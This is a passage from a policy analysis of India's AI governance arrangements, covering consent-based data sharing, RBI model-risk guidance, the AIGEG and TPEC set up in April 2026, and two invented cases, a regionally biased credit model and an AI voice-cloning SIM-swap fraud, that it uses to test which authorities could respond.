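The office also worries that withdrawals could make a model worse for underrepresented groups. If a speech model learned from a million Hindi speakers and a thousand Santali speakers, and 500 people in each group withdrew, it would lose 0.05% of its Hindi speakers and half of its Santali speakers. The office therefore proposes "impact-aware" withdrawal, in which developers would assess how large unlearning requests affect fairness, with safeguards where removal would hurt an underrepresented group. AMLEGALS considers this one of the more controversial proposals, with reason, because people from small communities could find it harder to withdraw their data than people from large ones. The data protection Act gives individuals a right to erasure, which an explanatory paper cannot narrow. The developer could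 avoid the conflict by recruiting new Santali speakers, at some cost.

At inference, when the finished model scores a new applicant, the lender also needs that applicant's consent. The software would check a second token before the model saw any data. This part is already in use, at least on a small scale. *DEPA Private Inferencing*, by iSPIRT, the volunteer group that conceived DEPA, reports more than two million private inferences on customers' data in banking, financial services and insurance within two weeks. The figure shows that the software can handle a fair amount of traffic, but not how often it blocked improper requests. The office would also add AI firewalls, which filter what enters and leaves a model, according to the *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026) from the Data Security Council of India, an industry body.

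The last stage concerns agents, AI systems that act on their own. A borrower might ask an agent to approach ten lenders and find the cheapest loan. The agent would have to carry her token, release only the data the token allowed, and log every disclosure. The operator would need a kill switch to stop the agent if it started sending her records to companies she had not approved.

No single body could run this arrangement. Going by their mandates, the work would divide roughly as follows.

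| Task | Who would do it | Can they compel the lender? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the legal conditions for consent | MeitY, under the data protection Act | Yes |
| Agree on one token format across sectors | AIGG, with advice from the TPEC | No |
| Require lenders to use the format | RBI | Yes |
| Test the software and the model | The lender's own staff, then the IndiaAI Safety Institute | The institute cannot |
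| Investigate misuse and impose penalties | Data Protection Board, and the RBI for breaches of its lending rules | Yes |

The AIGG's contribution is a small part of the table, but without a common format the tokens would not work across sectors.

### Criticisms of the techno-legal approach

The office admits that many of the tools are immature, lack common standards and have no formal legal recognition, DT Next reported. Without that recognition, a lender that keeps perfect consent logs cannot be sure that a court or regulator will accept them as proof. The office proposes a gradual approach in which the Safety Institute develops tools, companies practise with them, and the government refines the controls as evidence comes in. Meanwhile, the office expects deployment to keep outpacing safeguards. People harmed in this period will have to rely on after-the-fact enforcement, which the office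 considers inadequate.

AMLEGALS also doubts that smaller companies can afford to build compliance into their systems. The office replies that these companies can use India's digital public infrastructure, such as the Aadhaar identity system, the UPI payment network and DigiLocker, a government service for storing documents. This is a good answer for identity and consent, because the state has already paid for most of the systems needed. It is less convincing for bias testing, because a startup would still need test data in the languages its customers speak.

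According to *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026), many public officials lack the expertise to audit algorithms, and state and municipal authorities are further behind than the financial and telecom regulators. Agencies that buy AI systems often depend on vendors' assurances because vendors protect their code and training methods as trade secrets. Automated logs would help only if the contract gave the agency access to them and its staff could interpret them.

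A draft handbook on using DEPA for AI training also led critics to ask whether individual consent can protect people adequately. Someone who urgently needs a loan, for example, will agree to almost anything on the screen. In *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*, Shekhar, an iSPIRT volunteer, acknowledges the criticism and replies that the handbook is a draft for discussion and that DEPA's modular design can evolve. The white paper contains a better reply. The office treats differential privacy and secure training environments as necessary additions to legal rights, and these protections work even when the borrower has not read what she agreed to.

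#### Models trained abroad

Many of the models Indians use come from foreign companies, which may not have built in any Indian safeguards. Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026) lists this among the main challenges. The office proposes turning Indian legal requirements into technical controls that work across borders and fit international safety norms.

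How well these measures work for foreign companies depends on the stage at which they apply. A foreign company can add a consent check or an AI firewall for its Indian users after it has finished the model, but it cannot obtain tokens for data it collected years ago. The data protection Act covers processing abroad when a company offers goods or services to people in India. The Data Protection Board could therefore pursue a foreign chatbot company, but it would need training records held in another country.

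Models that anyone can download are harder still to regulate, as content labelling shows. To deal with deepfakes, the office wants disclosure, persistent identifiers and cryptographic metadata, which is a tamper-evident record of where a file came from. Generators would attach these when creating an image or video, and platforms would preserve them when distributing it. But anyone who runs a downloaded generator can remove its labelling code. The office also wants platforms to log usage, detect repeat offenders and coordinate their incident reports. These measures can catch some unlabelled fakes once they circulate, though not in private messages that a platform cannot read.

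Testing may be the most practical response to foreign models. The office wants evaluations made for India because Western benchmarks do not reflect local languages, accents and skin tones. The Safety Institute could run these tests on any model it can access, wherever the developer trained it, and warn Indian buyers about the results.

#### People who never chose the system

The office distinguishes AI users from AI subjects, the people about whom a system makes decisions. A user can close a chatbot they dislike, but a widow whose pension stops because a fraud-detection model flagged her account did not choose the model and may not know it exists. Proof of consent is little help to her because she had no real choice. Vision IAS notes in its summary that people in Indian healthcare and welfare are often subjects with no way to contest the outcome.

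The office asks for specific protections for such people, human supervision at critical decision points, and procedures for handling grievances. These are the right remedies, but Indian law does little to guarantee them. According to *India's AI Policy Landscape*, citizens have no explicit, enforceable right against decisions made solely by automated systems. Section 17 of the data protection Act also lets the central government exempt state bodies from core duties such as giving notice and erasing data. And agencies often automate to reduce human involvement, so they have a reason to keep supervision to a minimum.

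A welfare department could adopt all of the office's suggestions immediately by putting a named official in charge of reviewing flagged pensions and telling claimants how to appeal. If it chose not to, the AIGG could recommend a change in the law and a civil society group could report the case to the incident database, but neither could restart a stopped pension.

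## How two AI failures would pass through the proposed bodies

The two failures are invented. The first builds up unnoticed over months, while the second is over within a day. Together they involve most of the authorities the AIGG was supposed to coordinate.

### A credit model that is wrong about one region

In a hypothetical case, four lenders license the same credit model from one software vendor. In one quarter, each lender scores 10,000 applicants from one region and rejects 30% of them. Elsewhere, the model rejects 18% of applicants with comparable incomes, debts and repayment records. The model treats irregular phone top-ups as a sign of risk, and many people in this region top up only after the harvest.

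| Invented figures for one quarter | One lender | All four |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the region | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Actual rejections, at 30% | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Expected rejections, at 18% | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Extra rejections | 1,200 | 4,800 |

A gap of 12 percentage points across 10,000 applications is far too large to be chance, so any lender that compared regions would find it. The cause is harder to find. One lender might blame a bad harvest, and another a new branch that attracted weaker applicants. Both explanations would look reasonable until somebody combined the four sets of figures and noticed the common vendor. Probably fewer than 4,800 people are affected, because some applicants rejected by one lender may apply to another and be rejected again by the same model.

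### The complaint to the lender

A shopkeeper who complains to her bank knows that it refused her a loan but cannot see how often it refuses people in other regions. If one in a hundred rejected applicants complains, the bank receives 30 complaints from the region. About 12 of them result from the flaw, but the bank cannot identify those 12 from the letters.

The bank can act immediately, since it can override the model's decisions or stop using it. The RBI expects lenders to have such controls. On 3 December 2026 it issued guidance that holds lenders accountable for the outcomes of every model they use, including those they buy, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. The June draft, the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), is more detailed and states that a lender "should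 not use any model that harms consumer". Under the draft, the lender's complaints procedure should cover the models that customers deal with. The lender should also test models for unfair treatment of groups of customers and recalibrate or redesign any that fail.

It is less clear that the bank has broken any law. The illustrative list by Ravindran's committee in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* includes four statutes that could apply to discrimination by AI recruitment tools, but has no entry for discrimination in lending. The Constitution forbids the state to discriminate by place of birth, which may help applicants rejected by a state-owned bank, but this ban may not cover private lenders, and the model uses phone records rather than place of birth. The consumer authority could act if the bank had advertised its lending as free of bias, but a higher rejection rate alone would be a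 weak case.

If the bank dismisses her complaint, the shopkeeper can take it to the RBI's ombudsman. But the 2021 version of the scheme excluded lenders' commercial decisions, and a bank would probably describe a refusal of credit as one.

### What the Reserve Bank can reach

The RBI is the first body in this case that can both see the whole pattern and stop it. The Banking Regulation Act of 1949 lets it inspect banks, demand information, give binding directions and impose penalties. The Reserve Bank of India Act of 1934 gives it similar powers over non-bank lenders. It could ask all four lenders for their rejection rates by region and order them to restrict the model until they had corrected it.

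The vendor is harder for the RBI to regulate because the RBI does not license ordinary software companies. It would regulate the vendor directly only if the vendor were a credit information company, which collects borrowers' repayment records. For other vendors, the draft relies on contracts, through which a lender should obtain enough technical documentation to validate the model, and audit rights for itself and its supervisor. The lender should also validate the model independently, whatever certificates the vendor supplies. If the vendor discloses too little, the lender should reduce the resulting risk, for instance by limiting how it uses the model.

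So the vendor would have to open its model to the RBI because it had promised its customers it would. This works as long as lenders can insist on the clause. A small cooperative bank may have little bargaining power against a large vendor, but a vendor that refused the clause could not sell to many Indian lenders if the RBI enforced the requirement on all of them.

The documents remain "guidance", and the RBI's binding directions override the draft wherever the two conflict. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the draft, since the RBI inspects the bank and can turn guidance into a direction. The more serious weakness is that the draft contains no general duty to tell the RBI when a lender finds a model too risky. The lender should report this to its own board's risk committee, so four boards could each receive a report on the same flaw without the RBI hearing of it.

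The RBI could find the connection through the model inventories that the draft also requires. Each lender should list its models with their developers, uses and risk levels, and keep each entry for at least ten years after it retires the model. An inspector who compared the four inventories would find the vendor's name in all of them. The RBI also tells lenders to consider the risk of depending on a few AI providers, but a lender may not know what its competitors buy.

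In August 2025, an RBI committee on AI in finance recommended that supervisors tolerate "first time/one-off aberrations", a recommendation that Ravindran's committee noted. Each of the four lenders could honestly claim a first mistake, but leniency towards all four would be reasonable only if somebody also made sure that the vendor corrected the model. The same RBI committee proposed a tiered system for reporting AI failures, including bias, and the RBI would learn of the common cause much earlier through such reports.

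### The Data Protection Board

The Data Protection Board could investigate how the lenders obtained and used the applicants' phone records. If applicants had consented to share them for billing but not for credit scoring, the lenders may have breached the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The Act also requires companies to ensure that personal data used to make a decision about someone is accurate and complete. But the phone records in this case are accurate, and the error is in the model's output. If the applicants had also consented to the use of their records for credit scoring, the Board might have no breach to punish.

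The shopkeeper would receive no money even if the lenders were found to have broken the Act, because its penalties go to the government. As with the RBI, any action would usually target the lender, which is responsible for the vendor that processes data on its behalf.

For now, the Board has nobody to open a case. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the Act's duties and penalties begin only on 13 May 2027. Courts have nonetheless been referring litigants to the Board, according to Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026). The shopkeeper could therefore go to court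 and be referred to a Board with no members.

### From the incident database to the AIGG

The complaints would not enter the national AI incident database automatically. Ravindran's committee wanted companies' grievance systems to be separate from it, which protects complainants' privacy but means that someone has to decide to file a report. The lenders might prefer not to. Researchers and civil society organisations could report instead, but they do not have the lenders' figures.

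If two lenders do report, an analyst could match the reports in minutes, provided the form had fields for the vendor, the model version and the region. The database also needs the number of applications, because an analyst can't calculate a rejection rate from 3,000 rejections without knowing that there were 10,000 applications. The committee wanted databases run by sectoral regulators to follow a common schema. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body, has published a draft schema for telecommunications and critical digital infrastructure, and lending would need a similar one.

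Next, the IndiaAI Safety Institute could test the model. It might feed in pairs of invented applicants who differ only in when they top up their phones, and count how often the answer changes. The institute cannot force the vendor to hand over the model, but it could get access through the RBI. Under the RBI's draft, lenders should write audit rights into their contracts that extend to "external experts" whom the supervisor engages, and the RBI could engage the institute. This would need an agreement between the two bodies and some staff, but apparently no new law.

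The TPEC would explain the result to the AIGG. A useful briefing would cover whether other models use phone records in the same way, which other sectors buy from the vendor, and whether the fault is in the data or in how lenders apply the scores. An insurer that used the same model to set premiums would fall under a different regulator, and the TPEC might be the first to point this out.

The AIGG could then issue guidelines asking lenders and insurers to compare outcomes by region before adopting a model. Lenders and insurers would not have to comply until their respective regulators acted. The AIGG's main contribution would be to get the RBI and the insurance regulator to use the same test. If the RBI had already ordered the lenders to correct the model, the AIGG would not help the shopkeeper further, though it might protect people about to be assessed by the model elsewhere.

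Finally, the AIGG could recommend a legal amendment. Parliament could forbid unjustified discrimination by private lenders, give applicants a right to an explanation, or let the RBI inspect AI vendors directly. The relevant ministry would have to draft the bill, and a new law can take years to apply. The main duties in the data protection Act begin 45 months after Parliament passed it. If nobody corrected the credit model for that long and applications continued at the same rate, the four lenders would make another 72,000 unwarranted rejections. An amendment may still be worthwhile for future cases, but the RBI has to settle this one with the powers it already has.

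### A cyberattack on a bank and a telecom operator

In the second invented case, attackers use AI to clone the voice of a manager at a telecom operator. They call the operator's help desk and persuade staff to issue replacement SIM cards for 2,000 customers. The customers' phones lose service, and the attackers receive the one-time passwords that a bank sends by text. An AI agent then logs in to one account after another and transfers the money out.

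The operator notices the unusual SIM replacements at 9 a.m. but does not yet know about the thefts. When the bank notices the transfers at 2 p.m., it does not know why passwords failed to protect its customers.

In September 2024, the government amended the Allocation of Business Rules to clarify who is responsible for cybersecurity. The amendment divided the work by type of problem, but an attack like this one involves several types at once.

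| Body | Its part of the work | What it can require after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In, under MeitY | Responding to cyber incidents, under the Information Technology Act | A report within six hours, system logs, and compliance with its directions |
| Home ministry | Cybercrime, including support for state police forces | Little from the companies directly; the police investigate under criminal law |
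| Telecom department | Security of telecom networks, under the Telecommunications Act of 2023 | A report from the operator within six hours, and changes to its security |
| National Security Council Secretariat | Overall coordination and strategic direction | Nothing from the companies; it works through other agencies |
| RBI | Security of banks and payment firms, under banking and payments law | A report from the bank, corrective measures, and penalties |

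The National Security Council Secretariat, which supports the council that advises the prime minister on security, is the closest thing to a coordinator in this field. A separate centre protects critical information infrastructure, meaning computer systems whose failure would endanger the country. Under rules from 2014, it oversees safeguards, monitoring and incident response in sectors such as energy, telecommunications and transport, so it may also join the case.

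The operator must report to CERT-In and the telecom department by 3 p.m., six hours after it noticed the attack. The bank must report to CERT-In by 8 p.m., and must also report to the RBI under the banking rules. CERT-In is therefore likely to be the first agency with reports from both companies. If it connects the reports quickly, it can warn other banks to stop trusting text messages to the affected numbers. Otherwise, the attackers may have until evening to try the same method on customers of a third bank.

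After May 2027, both companies will also have to notify the Data Protection Board and the affected customers if the attackers obtained personal data. Each company would then make three reports to authorities, six in total, before either one complains to the police.

The police can pursue the attackers for cheating by impersonation under section 66D of the Information Technology Act, and using a cloned voice is no defence. If a foreign company made the voice-cloning software, or volunteers published it for anyone to download, none of the bodies in the table has an obvious way to make them add safeguards. CERT-In could warn Indian companies about the tool, and the Safety Institute could test how convincing the voices are.

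The AIGG would be of little use on the day of the attack. A committee of senior officials cannot meet, receive a briefing and issue guidelines before 3 p.m., and trying to do so would only hinder CERT-In. It could do more beforehand, for example by getting the telecom department and the RBI to agree that operators should alert banks whenever a customer's SIM changes. Afterwards, the TPEC could advise on whether text messages are still safe enough for approving payments when voices are easy to clone.

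Regulators can make such changes without waiting for the AIGG. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the RBI issued consolidated cybersecurity rules for non-bank payment companies, including annual system audits, in response to vulnerabilities that AI creates. The RBI can do this for the firms it supervises, but it cannot tell a telecom operator how to check the identity of someone who asks for a new SIM.

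### A six-hour deadline and a promise of no penalties

A company that ignores CERT-In's reporting rule commits an offence under the Information Technology Act. By contrast, Ravindran's committee proposed that organisations report to the AI incident database voluntarily and in confidence, "without the threat of penalties".

Each approach suits its purpose. CERT-In needs to know about an attack while it can still limit the damage, and a company that fears for its reputation might otherwise wait a week. The AI database is meant to show why systems fail, which takes longer to work out and depends on engineers admitting details their lawyers would prefer to withhold.

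The six-hour rule would fit the credit model badly. CERT-In's list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems, but nobody attacked this model. The six hours would also have no clear starting point, which could be the first complaint, the first regional comparison or the day an engineer identified the phone records as the cause. If the government made such reports compulsory, a deadline of several weeks after a lender confirms a serious pattern would be more practical.

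The cyberattack would fall under both systems. The OECD definition that the committee adopted includes harm from the *use* of an AI system, so the cloned voice probably qualifies as an AI incident. The bank would have to tell CERT-In what happened, and it could also give the AI database a franker account of why its fraud-detection model missed the transfers. Its lawyers would want to know whether the RBI could read the second report and use it to fine the bank.

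The committee did not settle this. It wanted incident reports to be confidential, but it wanted law enforcement agencies to work with the Safety Institute and the TPEC on how to use them. It also suggested adding classified intelligence about AI-enabled attacks to the database. Both proposals are defensible, but they make a promise of confidentiality harder to believe.

If the body running the database promised not to penalise anyone, the promise would offer little protection, because other bodies impose the penalties. An office memorandum cannot cancel an offence that Parliament created or stop a customer from suing. The RBI could, however, publish a policy of treating a prompt and honest report as a reason for leniency. CERT-In and the Data Protection Board could do the same within the limits of their statutes, but full immunity would require an Act of Parliament.

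### What coordination could fix without a new law

The reporting duties overlap most in the cyberattack, where CERT-In, the RBI, the telecom department and eventually the Data Protection Board would all ask for roughly the same information. A single reporting form would help most in this case, and each agency could keep its own deadline and powers. The National Security Council Secretariat already has the mandate to arrange this for cyber incidents. If the secretariat had no seat on the AIGG, the group could easily design a second form for AI incidents without consulting it.

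In the credit case the authorities have too little information rather than too many reports. Several remedies need only an agreement between agencies:

- The RBI could collect regional rejection rates and the names of model vendors from lenders, and share the results with other regulators.
- The RBI could engage the Safety Institute to test models under the audit rights in lenders' contracts.
- Regulators could include the vendor and model version in every incident report, so that a flaw in lending also alerts the insurance regulator.

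The AIGG could propose all of these, and the RBI could decline. The RBI might reasonably worry about keeping supervisory data confidential, or about the harm to a vendor's business if an early, mistaken test result leaked.

Other gaps require legislation from Parliament. No agency clearly has the power to order an ordinary AI vendor to correct a model for all its customers at once. A private lender may be able to treat a region unfairly without breaking any statute, and an applicant who is refused a loan that way has no clear claim to compensation. The AIGG also cannot require anyone to report a failure that falls outside the existing rules.

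The vacancies on the Data Protection Board are in neither group. The law that creates the Board already exists, and the government can fill the posts without waiting for regulators to agree.

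## The bodies that the government created in April 2026

On 13 April 2026, MeitY created both bodies with two short office memoranda. Each lists members and tasks and contains almost nothing else. Two months earlier, a government summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* still listed the AIGG among the institutions to set up in the short term, so the name, chair and membership changed late.

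Ravindran's committee had left open who should create the coordinating body. MeitY created it with the approval of its own minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who also chairs it. This supports the Internet Freedom Foundation's earlier complaint that all the new bodies would be under MeitY's influence.

### Who sits on the AIGEG

The AIGEG has ten members, according to MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). A "secretary" in the table is the top civil servant of a ministry or department.

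| Office | Proposed AIGG | AIGEG |
|---|---|---|
| PSA | Chair | Member |
| IT minister | No seat | Chair |
| Minister of state (junior minister) for IT | No seat | Vice-chair |
| MeitY's officials | Representative | Secretary, as convener |
| Department of Telecommunications | Representative | Secretary |
| Department of Science and Technology | Representative | Secretary |
| NITI Aayog | Representative | Chief executive |
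| Chief economic adviser | No seat | Member |
| Department of Economic Affairs | No seat | Secretary |
| National Security Council Secretariat | No seat | Representative |
| Ministry of Home Affairs | Representative | No seat |
| Ministry of External Affairs | Representative | No seat |
| Regulators and sectoral bodies | Seven, including the RBI and SEBI | No seat |

Two ministries hold half of the group's ten seats. MeitY has three, and the finance ministry has two because the chief economic adviser works in its Department of Economic Affairs.

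Some of the changes fix faults in the earlier design, which left out the finance ministry and the National Security Council Secretariat. The secretariat can now object if the group designs an incident form that duplicates the existing ones.

The removal of the foreign ministry is harder to explain, because the AIGEG has to develop India's position on AI governance and diplomats will have to defend that position abroad. The home ministry, which deals with cybercrime, would also now be absent from a discussion of voice cloning.

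The largest omission is the regulators, which have no seat on the AIGEG even though its first task is still to coordinate policy across "ministries, departments and sectoral regulators". IAPP reported that this had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was, but called the two bodies a significant step towards carrying out the Guidelines.

The government presents the arrangement as a strength. According to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, the group will bring faster coordination and clearer decisions while regulators keep their "domain-specific roles". This argument has some merit, because a statutory regulator that sits on a minister's committee may find it awkward to reject the committee's conclusions later, and the RBI in particular guards its independence. The RBI also has an indirect link to the group, since the secretary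 for economic affairs is usually one of the government's nominees on its central board. The Data Protection Board could not have sent anyone because it has no members.

But regulators keep their legal roles whether or not they sit in the group, so this does not explain why they should be absent. A group without them can agree faster because it lacks the people most likely to raise practical objections. In the case of the credit model that rejected too many applicants from one region, the AIGEG would have to write to the RBI and wait for a reply. An easy way to reduce the problem would be to invite the RBI to a meeting, which the memorandum does not prohibit.

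MeitY did not specify how often the AIGEG should meet, how many members must attend, how it should settle disagreements or whom it should report to. It also did not give the group a budget or a secretariat. In Indian committees, the convener usually calls the meetings and circulates the papers, so MeitY's staff will probably do this work.

### Nine tasks from two documents

| AIGEG's task | Where it comes from |
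|---|---|
| Coordinate policy across ministries, departments and regulators, and oversee issues that cut across sectors | Guidelines |
| Review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that firms answer for compliance with Indian law | Guidelines |
| Oversee national initiatives on AI governance in the public and private sectors | Guidelines |
| Promote responsible innovation and beneficial uses of AI in key sectors | Guidelines |
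| Study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments | Guidelines |
| Develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance | Guidelines |
| Work with industry and others on a roadmap for deploying AI over the next decade | Economic Survey |
| Sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" | Economic Survey |
| Assess effects on the labour market in advance, and plan for mitigation and transition | Economic Survey |

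MeitY copied the first six tasks from the Guidelines almost word for word. The other three are why the group's name includes the word "Economic".

They come from the Economic Survey, an annual report that the chief economic adviser's team writes for the finance ministry. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the 2025-26 survey published in January 2026, proposed an AI Economic Council. The council would be "separate from the Governance Council", apparently meaning the AIGG. The chapter praised the AIGG and its expert committee as a strong foundation, so the council was meant to add to them.

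#### Why the economists wanted a council

India has a large workforce and a weak safety net. If companies adopt AI quickly, output may grow while people lose jobs faster than the economy can create new ones. If India delays adoption to protect jobs, its companies may remain unproductive. The economists concluded that the government should control the pace of adoption, and they called this one of the council's most urgent responsibilities.

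They supported the argument with a statistical study of the United States, whose office-based service industries are further ahead in using AI. They modelled the employment of non-supervisory staff in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025, accounting for wages, output, prices and interest rates. After December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, employment in these industries was higher than the earlier pattern would suggest, but it rose less when the economy grew. The economists found no comparable long-run change in the rest of the private sector.

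This is thin evidence for a warning about India. The model compares the periods before and after one date, so it also picks up other changes in those industries around then, such as the layoffs that followed technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic. The economists did not claim that AI caused the change, and they cited research that found little disruption of the American labour market so far. Their warning rests more on the argument that India's economy depends heavily on services, and that a government that waits for clear proof of job losses will have little time to retrain workers.

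The council was supposed to work with companies on a ten-year roadmap showing which kinds of jobs AI would affect, where job losses would be concentrated, and how many jobs AI would automate or assist. Universities and training schemes could then use the roadmap to prepare. The economists also suggested giving the council the power to sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". They wanted labour impact assessments before deployment, with transition plans that accounted for India's large informal workforce and regional differences.

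#### What MeitY adopted and what it left out

All three ideas entered the AIGEG's terms of reference with little change, but other parts of the proposal did not. The economists wanted every major deployment or policy proposal to show a credible path to a net social and economic benefit, and they asked for strict limits on surveillance, the monitoring of workers, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions. They also recommended that regulations require product registration and transparency reports, which would let the government track how fast companies were adopting AI.

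The missing reports matter most for the roadmap, because without them the AIGEG depends on companies to volunteer which jobs they expect to cut. Companies have good reasons to keep such plans from their staff and competitors.

MeitY also merged the council with the governance group. Two bodies made up of mostly the same senior officials would have duplicated work and might have given ministries conflicting advice. In a single group, the chief economic adviser can object to a plan before the group approves it. But the minister responsible for promoting AI now chairs the discussion of whether to slow it down, whereas a separate council could have published its own view.

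The AIGEG also has no seats for the ministries of labour, skill development and education, which would carry out its economic tasks. If the group predicted that AI would eliminate half the call-centre jobs in a district, those ministries would have to retrain the workers and revise the courses.

#### How the sorting might work

The AIGEG has to classify uses of AI by readiness, and the memorandum lists four criteria: data availability, skills, legal frameworks and "capacity for labour adjustment". Suppose a state government wants AI to answer calls to a pension helpline that employs 400 people in a small city. It has years of recorded calls to train the system on, its vendor has the skills, and the law on using the recordings is reasonably clear. But few other employers in the city need call-centre staff, so the AIGEG might choose "pilot". The same software might be classified as "deploy"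 in Bengaluru, where the staff could find other work more easily. A useful classification would therefore have to consider where the technology is used as well as the technology itself.

None of the four criteria directly covers harm to the people a system makes decisions about. A fraud-detection model that wrongly stops widows' pensions would qualify for "deploy" if it had plenty of data, competent operators, no clear legal obstacle and no effect on employment. The AIGEG can consider such harm under its general task of studying risks, but it would have to add the criterion itself.

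MeitY attached no consequences to the categories. Government departments might follow them, but a private company such as a large bank could deploy a system that the AIGEG had marked "defer". Public funding could give the categories some force, since a startup that relies on it would care about a "defer" label. Unnamed officials expected the group to direct most funding to a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, according to Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*.

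The same officials expected the AIGEG to push for a unified legal framework for every company that offers AI tools in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. The framework would set boundaries for AI products and provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. The AIGEG could only recommend such a framework. Aryan also reported plans for consultations on which jobs AI would affect, a first step toward the roadmap.

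### The six members of the TPEC

MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) gives the committee six members:

- the secretary of MeitY, as chair
- Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras
- Rajat Moona, director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar
- a representative of NASSCOM, the association of software and services companies
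- a representative of the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), which NASSCOM set up
- a representative of MAIT, the association of IT hardware manufacturers

The TPEC's six tasks repeat what Ravindran's committee had suggested. MeitY left the old name in the text, so the TPEC formally provides expertise to the "AI Governance Group", although no body by that name exists.

More seriously, the copying left the TPEC with no economist and no tasks to match the three new economic ones that the AIGEG received. The AIGEG will have to rely on the chief economic adviser, NITI Aayog or outside help for advice on AI's effects on employment.

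News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) quotes a ministry statement that the committee's members come from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy. The description is fair, but Ravindran's committee had suggested a wider range of expertise.

| Expertise suggested in the Guidelines | Who could provide it |
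|---|---|
| Research and development in frontier technologies | Ravindran and Moona |
| Engineering, machine learning and data science | Ravindran and Moona, perhaps with the industry representatives |
| Law and public policy on emerging technologies | No named lawyer; the associations work on policy for their members |
| Public administration | The MeitY secretary |
| National security and law enforcement | No named expert; the DSCI knows cybersecurity |

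The associations presumably choose their own representatives, and even if one of them sent a lawyer, that lawyer would represent the industry. The committee has nobody from civil society, a consumer group or a trade union, and nobody whose job is to speak for people whom AI systems assess.

Industry associations hold three of the six seats, and the government's own official holds one of the other three. The associations bring useful knowledge, since NASSCOM can report whether small software companies could afford a proposed audit, and MAIT would know whether a requirement to label content on the device was feasible. But their members would have to obey any rules that followed, and many would prefer fewer rules. MeitY did not adopt the cap on industry's share that the Centre for Internet & Society had proposed.

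Ravindran provides continuity because he led both committees that designed the system. For the same reason, he is not the obvious person to tell the AIGEG that the design has a flaw. A committee with more academics could have included both him and someone who disagreed with him.

#### One official at both ends of the advice

The MeitY secretary, S. Krishnan, chairs the TPEC and is the AIGEG's convener. As secretary, he reports to Vaishnaw, who chairs the AIGEG, and heads the ministry that is preparing the planned AI law.

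Suppose the TPEC's academics concluded that MeitY's rules on labelling AI-generated videos were failing because people could easily remove the labels. Krishnan would chair the meeting at which they raised this, and he would probably approve the summary for the AIGEG and decide where it went on the agenda. Vaishnaw, whose ministry wrote the rules, would then chair the AIGEG's discussion. The criticism could therefore reach the AIGEG's other members without passing through anyone outside MeitY.

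Even a secretary acting in good faith could soften the criticism because he thought the rules needed more time. The arrangement also has advantages, because Krishnan knows which questions the AIGEG is about to discuss and can assign staff to a problem that the experts find. Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* describes the TPEC as a "standing expert advisory body". In practice it is closer to a ministry's consultative committee, which is useful for working out details but badly placed to challenge the ministry.

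The memorandum does not require members to declare their interests or the TPEC to publish its advice. It does not impose secrecy either, so the two academics could disagree in public. Without changing the membership, MeitY could make the advice more independent by sending the members' written comments to everyone on the AIGEG.

### A minister or a scientific adviser in the chair

India has some experience with a coordinating body under the PSA. On 19 February 2020, the cabinet approved the Empowered Technology Group (ETG) to oversee expensive decisions on buying and developing technology. The government announced twelve members, including five experts from industry and academia, according to NASSCOM's *Cabinet approves the constitution of a 12-member Technology Group*. The order that followed nine days later, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Constitution of an Empowered Technology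 Group* (2020), instead made the experts invitees who would attend at the chair's request.

That left the PSA and six senior officials: the heads of the atomic energy commission, the space commission and the defence research organisation, and the secretaries of MeitY, telecommunications, and science and technology. The posts of PSA and of the three secretaries also have seats on the AIGEG.

#### How the ETG gets ministries to listen

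A ministry that wants to spend more than 500 crore rupees (5 billion) on technology or research must take the proposal to the Empowered Technology Group (ETG) before it goes to the cabinet or to the finance committee that reviews large expenditure. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) sets out the steps in its *Standard Operating Procedures (SOP) for the Empowered Technology Group (ETG)*. The ministry submits the proposal with a self-appraisal form. The ETG's secretariat, in the PSA's office, assesses it and consults experts from public institutions, who must certify that they have no conflict of interest. The ministry then receives comments and must answer them point by point at a meeting that the PSA chairs.

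The comments are "recommendatory in nature", so the ministry may reject them. But the PSA's office advises the ministry to include the minutes and its answers with the note it sends to the cabinet. A minister who ignored a serious objection would then have to explain why to colleagues who had read the objection.

According to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Empowered Technology Group (ETG)*, the ETG made sure that the Department of Space's draft policy on remote sensing agreed with the Department of Science and Technology's policy on geospatial data. It also influenced how the space agency prices the technology that it transfers to companies. By the count in Outlook Planet's *Carbon capture utilisation and storage moves up on agenda*, the ETG had held 50 meetings and considered 89 proposals. It was still active in February 2026, when its advisory group met under Sood to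 discuss robotics, according to Construction World's *TAG Frames Strategic Roadmap for Robotics in India*. That advisory group is larger than the TPEC, with eight academics and nine members from industry and other sectors.

So a scientific adviser can chair a group of powerful officials and get departments to align their policies. The evidence is limited, because the PSA's office is describing its own achievements and both departments in the remote sensing case work in science, where a PSA has the most authority. The ETG has not had to settle a dispute between, say, the RBI and the home ministry.

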